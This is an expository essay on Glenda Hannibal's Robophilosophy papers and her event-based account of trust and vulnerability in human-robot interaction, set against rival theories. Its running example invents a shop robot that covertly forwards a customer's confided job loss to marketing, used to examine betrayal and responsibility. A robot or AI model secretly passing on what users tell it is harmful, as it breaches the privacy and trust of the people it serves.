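# Glenda Hannibal's Robophilosophy papers and her account of trust in social robots

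## Hannibal's Robophilosophy papers on robots in social life

Glenda Hannibal is a philosopher who studies how people classify robots, live and work alongside them, and come to trust them. She took a BA (2012) and an MA (2015) in philosophy at Aarhus University in Denmark, where she belonged to the research group PENSOR (Philosophical Enquiries into Social Robotics, 2012–2015). By 2015 she held a post at the University of Vienna. She later joined TU Wien, the city's technical university, where she earned a doctorate in computer science in 2022. According to a short biography from the University of Salzburg, *Glenda Hannibal*, she has since turned to trust and knowledge in explainable AI and recommender systems.

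Hannibal's work on robots consists of papers and talks at the Robophilosophy conferences, mostly about robots in schools, homes and workplaces, and an account of trust between people and robots. She set out that account in *The Trust-Vulnerability Relation* (2023), a dissertation that Astrid Weiss supervised.

Definitions of "robot" are so loose that some common ones include smartphones. According to the chapter *Social Robots and Society*, researchers who define the term usually mean a machine with a body that performs certain tasks, using sensors to take in information about its surroundings and actuators to respond. A social robot is a robot built to interact with people through speech, gesture or other social cues. A talking receptionist robot is therefore a social robot, unlike a welding arm. Human-robot interaction (HRI) is the field that studies how people and robots deal with each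 other.

Relying on something means counting on it to perform as expected, as a cyclist counts on the brakes. Interpersonal trust, the kind people place in one another, goes beyond reliance. Vulnerability means being open to harm, loss or disappointment, and philosophers dispute which of these senses fit a robot. Research on human-robot interaction has long linked interpersonal trust with vulnerability. McKenna, Ahmad and colleagues observe in *A Meta-analysis of Vulnerability and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* that researchers in the field often define trust as a process in which one party becomes vulnerable to another, but then give the vulnerability little attention.

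### The conference series

The Robophilosophy conferences began in Aarhus in August 2014. Johanna Seibt, the Aarhus philosopher who coordinated PENSOR, organized the first with Raul Hakli and Marco Nørskov. The series has continued every two years, in Aarhus again in 2016, in Vienna in 2018, online in 2020, and in 2022 and 2024. Hannibal contributed to all six.

Seibt coined the word "robophilosophy" in 2013, with "robo-ethics", a term Giuseppe Veruggio had introduced in 2004, in mind. She wanted a wider term because she thought social robots raise questions for every branch of philosophy. The Aarhus group uses it for philosophy of, for and by social robotics. In *Learning How to Live With Robots*, a Goethe-Institut interview from around the time of the 2020 conference, she said social robotics had been a research field for about two decades.

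The organizers of the first conference explained their aim in the welcome to its programme book, Aarhus University's *Robophilosophy* (2014). They wrote that philosophers have usually asked what truth, justice or agency is by looking for the conditions something must meet to count as true, just or an agent. Once machines take part in social life, they added, philosophers also have to decide whether those conditions should apply only to humans. The organizers identified several issues that ran across the 46 talks, including whether some human capacities resist simulation and whether people should want social robots at all. The issue closest to Hannibal's first paper is what they called "conceptual augmentation", the question of whether we should describe dealings between people and robots with the distinctions we already have or need new ones.

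### Schoolchildren and the NAO robot

Hannibal's 2014 paper, *'Dynamic' Categorization and Rationalized Ascription*, starts from earlier HRI studies, which found that children and adults who meet a social robot attribute mental states, biological properties, sociality or moral status to it in one context but not in another. This categorization is "dynamic" because a person classifies the same robot as a thing, a living being or a social partner at different times and in different situations.

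The larger studies had involved American children, and Hannibal wanted to know whether Danish children would behave the same way. She ran a small pilot at Løsning Skole with NAO, a humanoid robot a little over half a metre tall, and found that the way the pupils referred to it changed over time and between situations. She concluded cautiously that their categorization of NAO "could be" dynamic. Peter Kahn, a psychologist at the University of Washington, gave a plenary lecture at the same conference on related work, including an experiment on whether children and adults believe a humanoid robot can have moral standing.

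That caution seems right. The bibliography dblp lists the paper at five pages, and one pilot at one school cannot do much to confirm or overturn the American results. There are also more ordinary explanations to rule out. If a child calls NAO "he" in the first lesson and "it" in the last, the child may have moved the robot from one category to another, or may have learned how it works and corrected a mistake. Changes between situations are better evidence than changes over time, because learning would not explain why a child goes back and forth. Even then, a word is only a rough guide to a belief, since sailors have long called ships "she".

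Hannibal was more interested in what would follow if the claim were true, and she raised two questions. One belongs to ontology, the study of what kinds of things there are, and asks whether some categories depend on the situation as much as on the object. On a familiar view, a thing belongs to a category because of its properties. NAO's properties hardly change during a lesson, so on that view a child who treats it as a machine, then as a companion, then as a machine again must be wrong at least once. If the child is responding sensibly to what is going on in the room, there is reason to doubt the view.

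The other question is whether it can be rational to classify in this way. Calling the same robot alive and later not alive is a contradiction only if both descriptions answer the same question. A pupil who plays with NAO and afterwards helps to pack it into its case may well be answering two different questions. Anyone who defends the children has to show that the question does change with the context, because otherwise their "dynamic" classification is just confused.

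At that conference, Seibt addressed the same shortage of concepts by proposing many new ones. She proposed to classify interactions with robots by how fully the robot carries out each of the processes that make up a human interaction. A process can occur in full or in one of five weaker modes, which she named approximating, displaying, mimicking, imitating and replicating. With at least six possibilities per process, an interaction that involves three processes has at least 6³, or 216, possible forms. Hannibal's pilot suggests that children instead get by with a few familiar concepts and switch between them.

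In *The NAO robot as a Persuasive Educational and Entertainment Robot (PEER)*, Bertel and Hannibal (2015) reported a case study of how pupils in Danish primary schools talked about and handled the NAO robot. They asked whether NAO served as a tool, a social actor or a "simulating medium", and whether that classification stayed fixed or developed during the interaction. The question matters to teachers because programming a tool is a different exercise from talking to a sort of classmate.

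Hannibal returned to classification a decade after the pilot with *Categorizing Robots as Living or Non-living: From Descriptive to Normative Assessments*, a paper for the 2024 International Conference on Social Robotics that came out in April 2025. The subtitle describes a move from how people classify robots to how they ought to classify them. The pilot had already involved a normative question, whether a shifting classification is rational. The later paper focuses on one of several contrasts that the 2014 study did not separate, which should make the normative question easier to handle. Whether a robot is alive is a narrower question than whether it has a mind, a social role or moral status, and a person could reasonably give a fixed answer to the first and shifting answers to the rest.

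### Everyday life as roboticists imagine it

In 2016 Hannibal turned from the people who meet robots to the people who build them. Critics of social robotics had by then written a great deal about agency, gender, emotion and empathy, but she argued in her talk *Bringing the Notion of Everyday Life Back to the Center of Social Robotics* that they had neglected everyday life, the notion that motivates the whole field. Roboticists justify social robots by the prospect of putting them into everyday life, but nobody had properly established what they mean by "everyday life" or how the phrase gets its content.

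Hannibal proposed that researchers study empirically how engineers in social robotics and HRI interpret the notion of everyday life and construct it in their own work. She distinguished this from laboratory studies, in which sociologists observe scientists at work to see how they produce facts. Hannibal was concerned with an idea that engineers bring into the laboratory from outside and then design around. This might matter because an engineer who pictures everyday life as a tidy flat with one elderly resident will build a different machine from one who pictures three children and a dog, even if neither has ever stated or checked that picture.

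The talk offered only very general suggestions on method, so it is best read as a call for research. Hannibal and Karolina Zawieska partly answered that call seven years later in an article for *Frontiers in Robotics and AI* (2023). In 2018, Weiss and Hannibal had described the introduction of robots into daily life as "the primary incentive" for social robotics. Hannibal and Zawieska criticize roboticists for often treating the spread of robots into daily life as only a matter of time, even though the public often hesitates to accept them. They attribute this view to technological determinism (the belief that technology develops along its own course and society follows), plain optimism, or both.

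In the editorial *Towards HRI of everyday life*, which introduced a collection on the subject in 2025, Zawieska and Hannibal found that HRI researchers typically approach everyday life through settings, activity, population or methodology. A study may count as "everyday" because it takes place in a kitchen, involves an ordinary chore, has participants who are not engineers, or is done in the field. Meeting one of these criteria doesn't guarantee meeting the others. For example, a study in which students spend twenty minutes fetching a cup from a robot in a mock kitchen has an everyday setting and activity, but it tells us little about living with the robot.

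Zawieska and Hannibal therefore wanted HRI to treat everyday life as a research topic in its own right. They drew on sociology, which has long studied the everyday, and built on the notion of "lived experience", roughly what ordinary days are like for the person living them. Their overview does some of what Hannibal had asked for in 2016, but it covers how everyday life figures in published studies, whereas she had proposed studying the engineers themselves.

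### Robots and the standing of workers

The 2018 conference moved to the University of Vienna, and its themes were politics, power and public space. Hannibal, then an independent researcher in Denmark, appeared twice. The abstracts are in the programme book, the University of Vienna's *Robophilosophy 2018 / TRANSOR 2018* (2018).

With Felix Lindner, then a lecturer at the University of Freiburg, she organized a workshop on how to make social robotics more transdisciplinary, meaning that disciplines would share a research agenda and a methodology instead of just reading each other's results. They wanted participants to work in small groups after the invited talks instead of only listening. One speaker, the consultant Erich Prem, held up the robotics of the 1980s as a model. Researchers then drew inspiration from insects and other animals, and their work eventually led to robot vacuum cleaners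 and lawn mowers, whereas social robotics still takes much of its vision of the humanoid from science fiction. Hannibal kept up this interest by editing an issue of the journal *Interaction Studies* with Weiss, titled *Envisioning Social Robotics* (2020).

Her other contribution, a talk with Søren Schack Andersen of Aarhus, contains more of an argument. It was about the acknowledgement of workers in a society where robots do part of the work. Hannibal and Andersen examined the distinction between a task and the individual who performs it, which people on both sides of the debate take for granted. They objected that this distinction can be used as a premise for or against bringing robots into the workplace, depending on how one interprets it.

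A hospital porter's job illustrates the problem, though the example is not from their abstract. If what matters is that patients get moved, the task is separable from the porter, a robot can do it, and the porter loses only drudgery. Someone who opposes the robot can start from the same separation and conclude that the hospital is treating the porter as a mere bearer of tasks, when the porter is respected for being the one who moves the patients. Hannibal and Andersen concluded that either one of the interpretations is wrong, or at least inapplicable to robots, or the distinction itself is faulty.

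Hannibal and Andersen also claimed that, whichever of these interpretations is true, robots in the workplace will affect how far society acknowledges work, and with it the social recognition of people who work beside robots or lose their jobs to them. This is the more contestable half of their argument. A defender of automation could reply that people have often attached their self-respect to new work when their old work disappeared. Hannibal and Andersen can accept that reply, because they only need the effect to be significant and missing from arguments that consider tasks alone.

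In the next paper, *Working Alongside Service Robots*, Anna Dobrosovestnova and Hannibal (2020) considered what happens to employees in service industries when a social robot is introduced in their workplace. The paper appeared in *Culturally Sustainable Social Robotics*, the proceedings of the fourth Robophilosophy conference.

In the abstract of the accompanying talk, *The Promise of Human-Robot Co-Working and the Implications for Workplace Identity Performance*, Dobrosovestnova and Hannibal say that an important difference between human and robotic workers is that humans can perform an individual identity through their work. A waiter can be brisk or theatrical, have a bad day, or let a regular customer see that the cheerfulness is partly an act. They describe a service robot as "imprisoned" in one role, that of the friendly and consistent helper.

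To explain why this might trouble human colleagues, Dobrosovestnova and Hannibal borrowed two concepts from feminist studies of workplace identity, naturalization and normalization. Roughly, naturalization occurs when people take a way of behaving for part of someone's nature, as when an employer assumes that women are simply warm and so sees no skill or effort in their warmth. Normalization makes a way of behaving the standard for everyone. A robot that never tires of being pleasant could make friendliness look like a built-in feature of service staff, and it could set a level of consistency that no person can keep up for a whole shift. They spoke of psychological and political challenges, and the political one is perhaps easiest to see here, because the employer decides what counts as good service.

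How serious the danger is depends on whether managers and customers measure staff against the robots, which conceptual work can't establish. They might instead value a human waiter more for being unpredictable. Dobrosovestnova and Hannibal claimed only that the robots "may" present these challenges. A year later, they continued the argument with Tim Reinboth in *Service robots for affective labor* (Dobrosovestnova, Hannibal and Reinboth, 2021). The three point out that hotels, tourism firms and entertainment companies are looking to robots for work in which, as sociologists of labour recognize, emotions play a principal part. They contrast this sociological tradition with the models of emotion that guide the research, design and deployment of service robots.

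### Explanations on request

At the 2022 conference, Hannibal and Lindner, her partner from the Vienna workshop, discussed a conflict between transparency and apparent agency in robots. *Towards a Questions-Centered Approach to Explainable Human-Robot Interaction* (Hannibal and Lindner, 2022) begins with the demand that AI systems be transparent, so that users can find out why a system did what it did. But designers of social robots try to give them apparent agency, the impression that the robot acts for itself, because this makes interaction smooth and intuitive. A robot that kept announcing its sensor readings would be very transparent, but people would stop treating it as a social agent.

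Hannibal and Lindner base their solution on how explanation works in conversation. They treat a question as an information-seeking act, which shows that the person asking wants to know something. A robot should therefore explain itself when questioned, but need not do so otherwise. People explain themselves to each other in much the same way, so explaining on request can make a robot transparent without spoiling its appearance of agency. They end with a preliminary taxonomy of questions that sets out the kinds of explanation a robot can or should be able to give.

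The proposal is attractive, but some of the original conflict remains in the answers. Suppose a delivery robot stops in a corridor and a nurse asks it why. It could answer that it wanted to let the nurse pass, or that its software detected an obstacle less than a metre ahead. The first reply keeps up the appearance of an agent, while the second tells the nurse more about the machine. A taxonomy of questions does not by itself determine which reply the nurse should get. Transparency also matters most for users whom the robot's manner has thoroughly taken in, and they may never ask because they don't realise there is anything to ask about.

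Hannibal's paper at the 2024 conference, *A Metaphilosophical Analysis of the Trolley Problem for the Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles*, is about self-driving cars rather than social robots. In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill several people unless someone diverts it towards one. Writers on autonomous vehicles have often used this thought experiment to discuss fatal accidents. To examine whether it can guide the ethics of vehicles in real traffic, Hannibal compared how philosophers use thought experiments with how scientists and engineers solve problems. A philosopher stipulates the outcomes to isolate a moral principle, while an engineer works with uncertain sensor data and can consider options that the thought experiment excludes, such as better brakes. Hannibal hoped that clarifying this difference would help the two professions understand each other, which had also been the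 purpose of the 2018 workshop. As of June 2026, her publication list at the University of Salzburg included no later Robophilosophy paper.

### Trust at the edge of the papers

The word "trust" does not appear in the titles of Hannibal's Robophilosophy contributions or in the abstracts from 2014 to 2022. It does appear in her speaker's biography for the 2020 talk, which describes a doctoral project on how "an emphasis on vulnerability can help inform studies on trust" between people and social robots. She was thus well into her work on trust when she and Dobrosovestnova wrote about waiters and hotel staff, but she kept the two subjects separate.

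Other speakers did discuss trust at these conferences. At the first one, Hans Bernhard Schmid, a philosopher at the University of Vienna, asked what must hold between partners who act together. He argued that seeing someone as a potential partner means addressing them with an expectation, and that the expectation itself gives them a reason to live up to it. Schmid considered this structure central to interpersonal trust. It explains how a person can sensibly keep trusting a partner who may be unreliable, because trusting them may help bring about the hoped-for cooperation. In 2018 Virginia Dignum and colleagues discussed how designers of social robots might achieve trust, and linked the question to accountability, responsibility and transparency.

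The paper on explanations is the closest of Hannibal's own conference papers to her work on trust, since both depend on apparent agency. In her dissertation, Hannibal says that HRI researchers have moved from trust as mere reliance to interpersonal trust because of robots with apparent agency. In the 2014 pilot, she suggested that what a child takes NAO to be depends on the time and the situation. Hannibal and Weiss (2022) later propose something similar for trust, which they call an "event approach", in *Exploring the Situated Vulnerabilities of Robots for Interpersonal Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*.

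## Can a robot be trusted, or only relied on?

Suppose a robot in a clothes shop asks a customer what she is looking for. She tells it her size, that she has lost her job, and that she needs something for an interview. The robot finds her a jacket that fits and wishes her luck. It also sends what she said to the shop's marketing department, and the next day she gets an email offering discounts to people who are out of work. This example is invented, but Hannibal also set her studies in a clothes shop, and one of her scenarios involved a mild breach of privacy by the robot.

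The customer might well say that she had trusted the robot. Some philosophers would say she had only relied on it, while others would agree that she had trusted it, wisely or not. The answer affects whether the robot betrayed or merely disappointed her, and whom she should complain to. Trust has become a central topic in human-robot interaction, but Wacquez, Zibetti and colleagues (2025), in *What Can Robots Teach Us About Trust and Reliance?*, still treat the meaning of trust in a robot as an open question.

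### Trust as reliance

The simplest answer is that trusting a robot means relying on it. In *What does it mean for AI to be 'trustworthy'?*, Assaad defends this answer for AI in general. She argues that AI systems resemble other machines in an important way, so trust is a matter of how reliably and safely people can use them for their intended purpose.

Hannibal explains reliance in terms of plans. Someone who plans to get to work on time relies on an alarm clock until they complete or abandon the plan. Because the clock has no intentions, its failure is disappointing, but any blame belongs to somebody else. In robotics, relying on a robot means predicting that it will perform its task. Researchers try to match people's trust to the robot's actual performance, because people leave a good robot unused if they trust it too little and may put themselves in danger if they trust a poor one too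 much.

On this view, the customer's trust was sound if the robot usually picks jackets that fit. The leak was a failure only if the robot's task included keeping information private. If the shop installed it to collect information, it worked as intended. She can't sensibly feel betrayed by the robot, but she can feel betrayed by the shop or the manufacturer if either promised discretion.

That has the merit of sending her complaint to people who can answer it, but it doesn't explain why she mentioned her job, which she probably wouldn't have typed into a ticket machine. A likely explanation, from the article *Overtrusting robots*, is that a robot's human-likeness invites people to trust it in a different way from a robot arm in a car factory.

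### Apparent agency

Hannibal's case for going beyond reliance starts from this difference in design. Engineers often give social robots a human-like body as well as social skills, so people read intentions into what the robots do. Hannibal treats social ability and human-like looks as separate. Her example is TARS, the sarcastic robot in *Interstellar*, which is sociable but looks like a block. She also distinguishes human-like design from people's habit of projecting human qualities onto things. An owner who names a vacuum cleaner imagines most of its personality, but much of the apparent personality of a robot that cries out for attention comes from its design.

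She calls the result "apparent" agency because she doesn't want to claim that robots are agents. She argues that people have to perceive the robot as an agent and treat it as one for an interaction to succeed, but they need not believe it has an inner life. Researchers can therefore stay agnostic about people's deeper beliefs, "if only for pragmatic reasons", as long as they can observe the effects of the design. She cites Kessler and colleagues, who found in 2017 that a trust questionnaire for machine-like systems and one for human-like robots gave different results in the same kind of social interaction. This suggests that the questionnaires measure different things, but not that either one measures interpersonal trust.

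To explain what interpersonal trust would add to reliance, Hannibal turns to the philosopher Annette Baier, who in 1986 described trust as reliance on another person's goodwill. Richard Holton later replaced goodwill with a readiness to feel betrayed, and Katherine Hawley replaced it with a belief that the other person has made a commitment. Hawley compares a friend who carelessly breaks a precious vase with a shelf that collapses under it. The owner may demand an apology from the friend, but it would be silly to demand one from the shelf.

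The shop robot resembles the shelf in some ways and the friend in others. According to Hannibal, people who trust a robot interpersonally presume that it will take their welfare and interests into account. The customer presumed something like this when she mentioned her job. Hannibal thinks experiments are needed to find out whether people who presume this go on to feel betrayed, as they would by another person.

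### The property approach

Whether they would be right to feel betrayed is another matter. The usual way to settle it is to ask what robots are like, which Hannibal calls the property approach. Hannibal and Weiss set out the resulting argument against robots roughly as follows:

1. A thing belongs to a certain category if and only if it has a certain property.
2. Everything in that category is an appropriate target of interpersonal trust.
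3. No inanimate object has the property.
4. A robot is an inanimate object.
5. So a robot does not belong to the category of appropriate targets.

In her dissertation, Hannibal considers two candidates for the property. One is higher mental states such as beliefs, intentions and emotions, which robots can only simulate. The other is the capacity for moral reasoning. Engineers can program a robot to follow ethical principles, but it won't reason out of concern for anyone. Hannibal illustrates the moral requirement with a hitman. A client may trust him to kill her boss without expecting him to be ethical, but she would be unwise to trust him with her own life, because that requires him to care about others. By the same reasoning, the customer could trust the robot about jackets without trusting it with secrets.

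The argument has a gap, because even if everything in the category is an appropriate target, something outside it could be one too. Similarly, a rule that all doctors may enter a ward doesn't exclude nurses. To exclude robots, the second premise has to be that *only* things in the category are appropriate targets. Most philosophers of trust would gladly accept that, but anyone who thinks a robot's appearance is enough will deny it.

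The property approach could also include robots if it counted the properties they seem to have, but a company could then make its robot a fit object of trust by giving it a warmer voice. On this view, the customer would have trusted the robot itself, and it would have betrayed her by breaking the expectation that its friendly manner created. The maker would matter only as the source of that manner. Hannibal quotes a 2013 warning from Atkinson and Clark that the mental shortcuts people use to judge one another are likely to mislead them about autonomous agents. She concludes that interpersonal trust can't be applied to robots directly, but she is unwilling to replace it with reliance, which leaves out people's experience of apparent agency.

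### Trust that is already there

In 2011, the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh argued that most theories of trust begin with separate individuals who decide whether to trust each other. He began instead with social life, where people's relations already contain trust and people often can't help trusting. On this "phenomenological-social" account, a robot's real nature matters less than how it appears to people and its place among them.

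Coeckelbergh thought that trust between people presupposes language, freedom and social relations. A robot that seems to use language and act freely can attract what he called "virtual trust" or "quasi-trust". He wrote that robots "appear trustworthy if they are good players in the social game" (quoted in Sweeney 2022, *Trusting social robots*). He added that creating such appearances, which others call deception, supports trust rather than undermining it.

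This explains the conversation in the shop rather well. Customers are used to assistants who hear about interviews and weddings and keep quiet about them, and the robot took the assistant's place. The customer trusted it without deciding to, and it would betray that trust by breaking the social rules it had seemed to follow. Coeckelbergh also recognized an indirect trust in the people who design and use a technology, which here means the robot's maker and the shop.

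The account handles the leak less well. A robot that secretly passes on what it hears can still play the social game very well, and the customer experiences nothing wrong until the email arrives. Coeckelbergh saw that people might expect too much of robots, and suggested adjusting their expectations, perhaps by changing how robots look. Safdari (2024), in *Toward an empathy-based trust in human-otheroid relations*, puts even more weight on the relation, arguing that trust in machines originates in empathy with them rather than in mere reliability. This view has the same difficulty, because a customer can't learn where her data goes by empathizing with a robot.

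### The event approach

Hannibal took her agnosticism about agency partly from Coeckelbergh, but her own proposal concerns single events rather than social relations. In her dissertation and her chapter with Weiss, she expects that philosophers won't settle the dispute about properties soon. Meanwhile, people do treat robots as agents, at least "in the moment" and even when they know better, and she argues that researchers have to account for this. She therefore proposes that researchers stop using the properties of the parties to distinguish trust from reliance, and ask instead whether an interaction between a person and a robot can count as an event of interpersonal trust.

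To decide what counts as an event of trust, Hannibal and Weiss appeal to a criterion of identity for events, which states when an event E and an event E* are identical. Hannibal admits that philosophers have not agreed on one. It also seems unsuited to her question, because it is for deciding whether, for example, the stabbing of Caesar and the killing of Caesar were one event or two. Confiding in an assistant on Monday and in a robot on Tuesday are plainly two events, and Hannibal needs to know whether they are of the same kind. To answer that, she has to list the features that make an event one of trust, so she still needs properties, though they are now properties of events.

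Hannibal calls agency, "or at least apparent agency", a sufficient criterion of interpersonal trust, and she names risk, uncertainty and vulnerability as necessary preconditions. She presumably means that apparent agency is enough once those preconditions hold, since nothing else would be necessary if it were sufficient by itself.

Hannibal and Weiss illustrate the preconditions with *Rest Energy*, a 1980 performance in which the artists Marina Abramović and Ulay held a drawn bow between them for about four minutes, with the arrow pointing at Abramović's heart. She later called it "the ultimate portrait of trust". If a steel clamp had held the arrow in Ulay's place, Abramović would have faced the same risk, uncertainty and vulnerability, yet most people would say that she was relying on the clamp rather than trusting it. The preconditions are therefore common to trust and risky reliance,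 and agency distinguishes the two. If someone gives the clamp a face and a soothing voice, Hannibal has to say that reliance has turned into trust. Her opponents deny this, and the event approach assumes it without argument.

The approach still describes the shop case well. The customer trusted the robot when she confided in it, seeing it as capable of discretion but unable to know what would happen to her words. Researchers can ask her whether she felt betrayed. They can also accept that she trusted the robot while she and it looked at jackets but saw it as shop equipment when she paid, much as the pupils in Hannibal's 2014 pilot changed how they referred to NAO. The shop and the manufacturer were presumably part of the circumstances rather than the objects of her trust.

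The robot is still not a proper object of trust, because it could not have kept quiet for the customer's sake. But the resemblance to trust between people goes beyond her attitude, because she really was open to harm.

Hannibal finds support in the philosopher Jonathan Tallant, who grants that feeling betrayed by a shelf would be inappropriate but says he could still feel that way, since "I am capable of doing the inappropriate". She takes this to show that a theory of trust shouldn't rule out trust in objects. Tallant's own conclusion is less helpful to her. Sweeney reports his example of a five-year-old, Wiley, whose sister tricks him into thinking that his blackboard is communicating with him. Tallant concludes that Wiley does trust the blackboard but shouldn't.

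Hannibal's closest reply is that her approach has the "practical aim" of bypassing the difference in kind between humans and robots. Philosophers can keep arguing about whether to widen the category of trusted things while researchers study what people do. That division of labour is fair, and it would be enough if she claimed only to describe people's behaviour. But she also says that the approach lets researchers speak "appropriately" of interpersonal trust in robots. This is justified if the phrase refers to the customer's attitude and situation, but not if it implies that the robot was a suitable thing to trust, because her approach bypasses that question.

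### Trust in the product

Sweeney, a philosopher at the University of Aberdeen, agrees that people trust social robots and asks what could make that trust reasonable. Her most direct evidence comes from a study by de Graaf and colleagues, who placed a rabbit-like robot in the homes of people over fifty. One participant explained to the robot that a visiting son had to take priority, and others missed it when it was gone. Most of these remarks are better evidence of attachment than of trust, since people can miss something they never trusted. But one participant said, "I only trusted it [the robot] when it believed me."

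She argues that friendly behaviour is fallible evidence of a cooperative attitude in a person but no evidence of one in a robot, because the robot has no attitudes. If people trust robots because they assume that a friendly manner reveals goodwill, their trust is based on a mistake. Sweeney avoids this conclusion by denying that people make that assumption. On her theory of "fictional dualism", a social robot is a product overlaid with a fictional character, which the user creates in response to the robot's features. Users can switch between the character and the product, as a filmgoer can grieve for a dead character and then go home.

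Her main example is PARO, a robot seal for elderly patients, whose imagined character she names Snowy. An owner can trust Snowy for being amusing and seeming to care, but only if they assume the PARO is a reliable product. If the owner read that PAROs recorded private conversations and sold them to a marketing company, they would no longer assume this, and their trust in Snowy should end too, even though Snowy behaved exactly as before.

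The shop robot is almost the same case. The customer trusted the character who wished her luck, and that trust was reasonable only if the machine did nothing contrary to its advertised purpose of helping her. If this was a betrayal, it lay in a hidden function. Sweeney wants manufacturers to disclose everything their robots can do, so on her account the maker is largely responsible, even though the customer's feelings are directed at the character.

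Sweeney can thus explain why the leak matters before anyone notices it, which Coeckelbergh can't easily do. Her test may be too easy to pass, though. If the shop puts up a small sign saying that the robot shares information with "partners", the robot is working as advertised, and it's hard to say what the customer's complaint is. Her confidence that users keep the product and the fiction apart is least convincing for PARO, since she notes that it is designed particularly for people with dementia. In *Rethinking Trust in Social Robotics*, Carli and Najjar (2021) also ask how far users should trust social robots, and they think it is hard to prevent people from seeing them as human-like.

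Emotional displays complicate the question further. Masotti, in *Emotional Cues and Misplaced Trust in Artificial Agents*, argues that people use certain emotions to judge whether someone is trustworthy, because in humans those emotions are a reliable sign. When a machine displays the same emotions, people's trust may be misplaced. *In Technology We Trust! But Should We?* (2023) separates reliability from affective trust and identifies robots with artificial emotional intelligence as the technology most likely to attract trust-like attitudes. Hannibal focused on the machine in a three-page conference paper, *Examining the Role of Genuine Emotions for Trustworthy AI* (Wibiral and Hannibal, 2023). If trustworthiness does require genuine emotions, then whether a robot can be trusted depends on a property of the robot after all, however the interaction goes.

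### Trust without trustworthiness

Massaguer Gómez (2025), in *Should we Trust Social Robots?*, accepts much of what Coeckelbergh and Hannibal say about people. Users can develop "something resembling interpersonal trust" towards a robot because they perceive it as trustworthy and treat it that way. But robots seem to lack the properties needed to be either trustworthy or untrustworthy. So the customer may have trusted the robot, or come close to it, but it could not have betrayed her.

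He concludes that people should not trust social robots, at least for now, because of the harm that could result and the "responsibility gaps" in which it is unclear who has to repair it. In the shop, for example, the manager might say that the manufacturer chose the settings, the manufacturer might say that the shop could have changed them, and the robot can't compensate anyone.

*(E)-Trust and Its Function* (2023) argues that trust exists because it helps people cope with their vulnerabilities, and that it can do so only if those they trust respond to being trusted. Institutions and even animals could respond in this way, but narrow AI systems, which handle a limited range of tasks, can't. People should therefore trust those who can respond to trust and answer for what they do, which for the customer means the shop rather than the robot.

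The claim about responsiveness looks weaker for a robot that runs on a large language model. A customer can ask such a robot to keep something private, and the request may change what it does. The point about responsibility still holds, because the robot can't be held accountable for ignoring her.

Llorca Albareda, Liedo and Martínez-López give the sceptics a more hopeful reply in *Trusting the (un)trustworthy?*. They argue that social care robots can be trustworthy in a rational sense and in a thin motivational one, and they propose "sociotechnical trust" in teams of humans and robots. In the shop example, the customer would be trusting the robot together with the staff who run it. That is probably close to what she had in mind when she walked in, and she could ask the staff to explain the email.

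## Does talk of vulnerability carry over from people to robots?

Hannibal's central thesis, the trust-vulnerability relation, is that vulnerability is a precondition of trust. A person whom nothing could harm or let down would have no need to trust anyone. The thesis is fairly easy to accept for the customer who told a shop robot about her lost job, since she had something to lose by telling it. It is harder to know what to say about the robot, which Hannibal also calls vulnerable.

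### Why trust needs vulnerability

Hannibal takes the core of her argument from the sociologist Barbara Misztal. People trust others because they need help that they can't guarantee, and needing it leaves them open to harm. Anyone who could meet every need alone would not have to trust others. The philosophers Wanderer and Townsend illustrate the point with a paranoid parent who watches the babysitter through a "nanny-cam". The parent collects excellent evidence of the sitter's good conduct, but the more closely the parent watches, the less the parent trusts the sitter.

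Hannibal complains that HRI researchers have mostly tried to strengthen trust by making robots safer, which lowers the risk, and more transparent or human-like, which lowers the uncertainty. On this approach, vulnerability looks like leftover danger that better engineering will remove. In 2018 Wagner and colleagues took a popular definition by Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), on which trust is a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, and replaced vulnerability with risk because risk is easier to compute.

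Hannibal objects that designers who try to eliminate vulnerability also undermine the need for trust. That follows only if they eliminate it completely, and losing the need for trust may not be bad. Most airline passengers would happily accept a safer plane that required less trust in the pilot. Her argument shows that trust requires vulnerability, but not that anyone should preserve vulnerability for the sake of trust.

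Hannibal's argument also relies on a claim by Brené Brown, a researcher on shame, that people who accept their vulnerability become able to form closer ties. Hannibal adds that the person who trusts gets support, while the other person gets a chance to help. Both also negotiate, by showing some weaknesses and hiding others, until they settle on what they can reveal without serious harm. This is convincing about friends, but a customer who only wants a jacket has less to gain from such an exchange.

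Hannibal also thinks researchers misunderstand where vulnerability comes from. Following Coeckelbergh, she holds that it arises as people engage with the world, and is neither an objective feature of a person nor just a feeling. The customer's unemployment made her vulnerable to the robot only once she mentioned it, and it would have made her less vulnerable to an assistant with no access to the mailing list. On this view, a person's vulnerability changes during an encounter, which fits Hannibal's idea of trust as an event.

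### Mutual exposure in *Rest Energy*

Hannibal's three preconditions of trust are easy to tell apart in Abramović and Ulay's performance with the drawn bow. The risk is that the arrow could kill Abramović. The uncertainty is that neither artist can be sure nothing will slip in the next four minutes. Abramović's vulnerability is her exposure, since she has given up control of the situation.

Abramović's heart was racing because the arrow pointed at her, but Ulay's vulnerability is less obvious. Hannibal describes a careful balance in which he tries not to harm Abramović and she does not want to come to harm, which leaves open what Ulay himself is exposed to. *Designing Mutually Vulnerable Human-Robot Interaction* (Daus, 2021) offers a clearer account, in which two people are mutually vulnerable when they face the same risk, even if it would hurt them in different ways. If a treatment fails,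 the patient may lose her health and the doctor his reputation. If the string slips, Abramović loses her life and Ulay has to live with having killed her, so each has their own reason to keep still.

Suppose a robot holds the string instead of Ulay. As with the steel clamp, Abramović is still exposed, but if the string slipped, the robot would lose nothing that it could mind losing. Now suppose Ulay holds the string again and the robot stands where Abramović stood. The arrow might wreck it, and the loss would fall on whoever paid for it. People who disagree about robot vulnerability disagree about whether this robot is vulnerable or merely breakable.

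### The guiding definition

Hannibal builds the three conditions into a "guiding definition" of trust, which she offers as a first step. If A is the one who trusts, B the one A trusts and C the thing A trusts B to do, it comes to this:

1. A might come to harm if B does not do C.
2. It is uncertain whether B can do C and whether B will do it.
3. Given both, A trusts B to do C in situation S if and only if A voluntarily agrees to accept vulnerability.

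The first condition excludes cases in which nothing depends on B. The second covers both ability and willingness, since the customer might doubt that the robot can or will keep a secret. S stands for a particular place and time. Hannibal says that A and B must both be autonomous agents, but A must be able to trust, while B need only be able to perform the task. A robot can therefore be B without being vulnerable in any sense, and its own vulnerability matters only if it is supposed to do the trusting.

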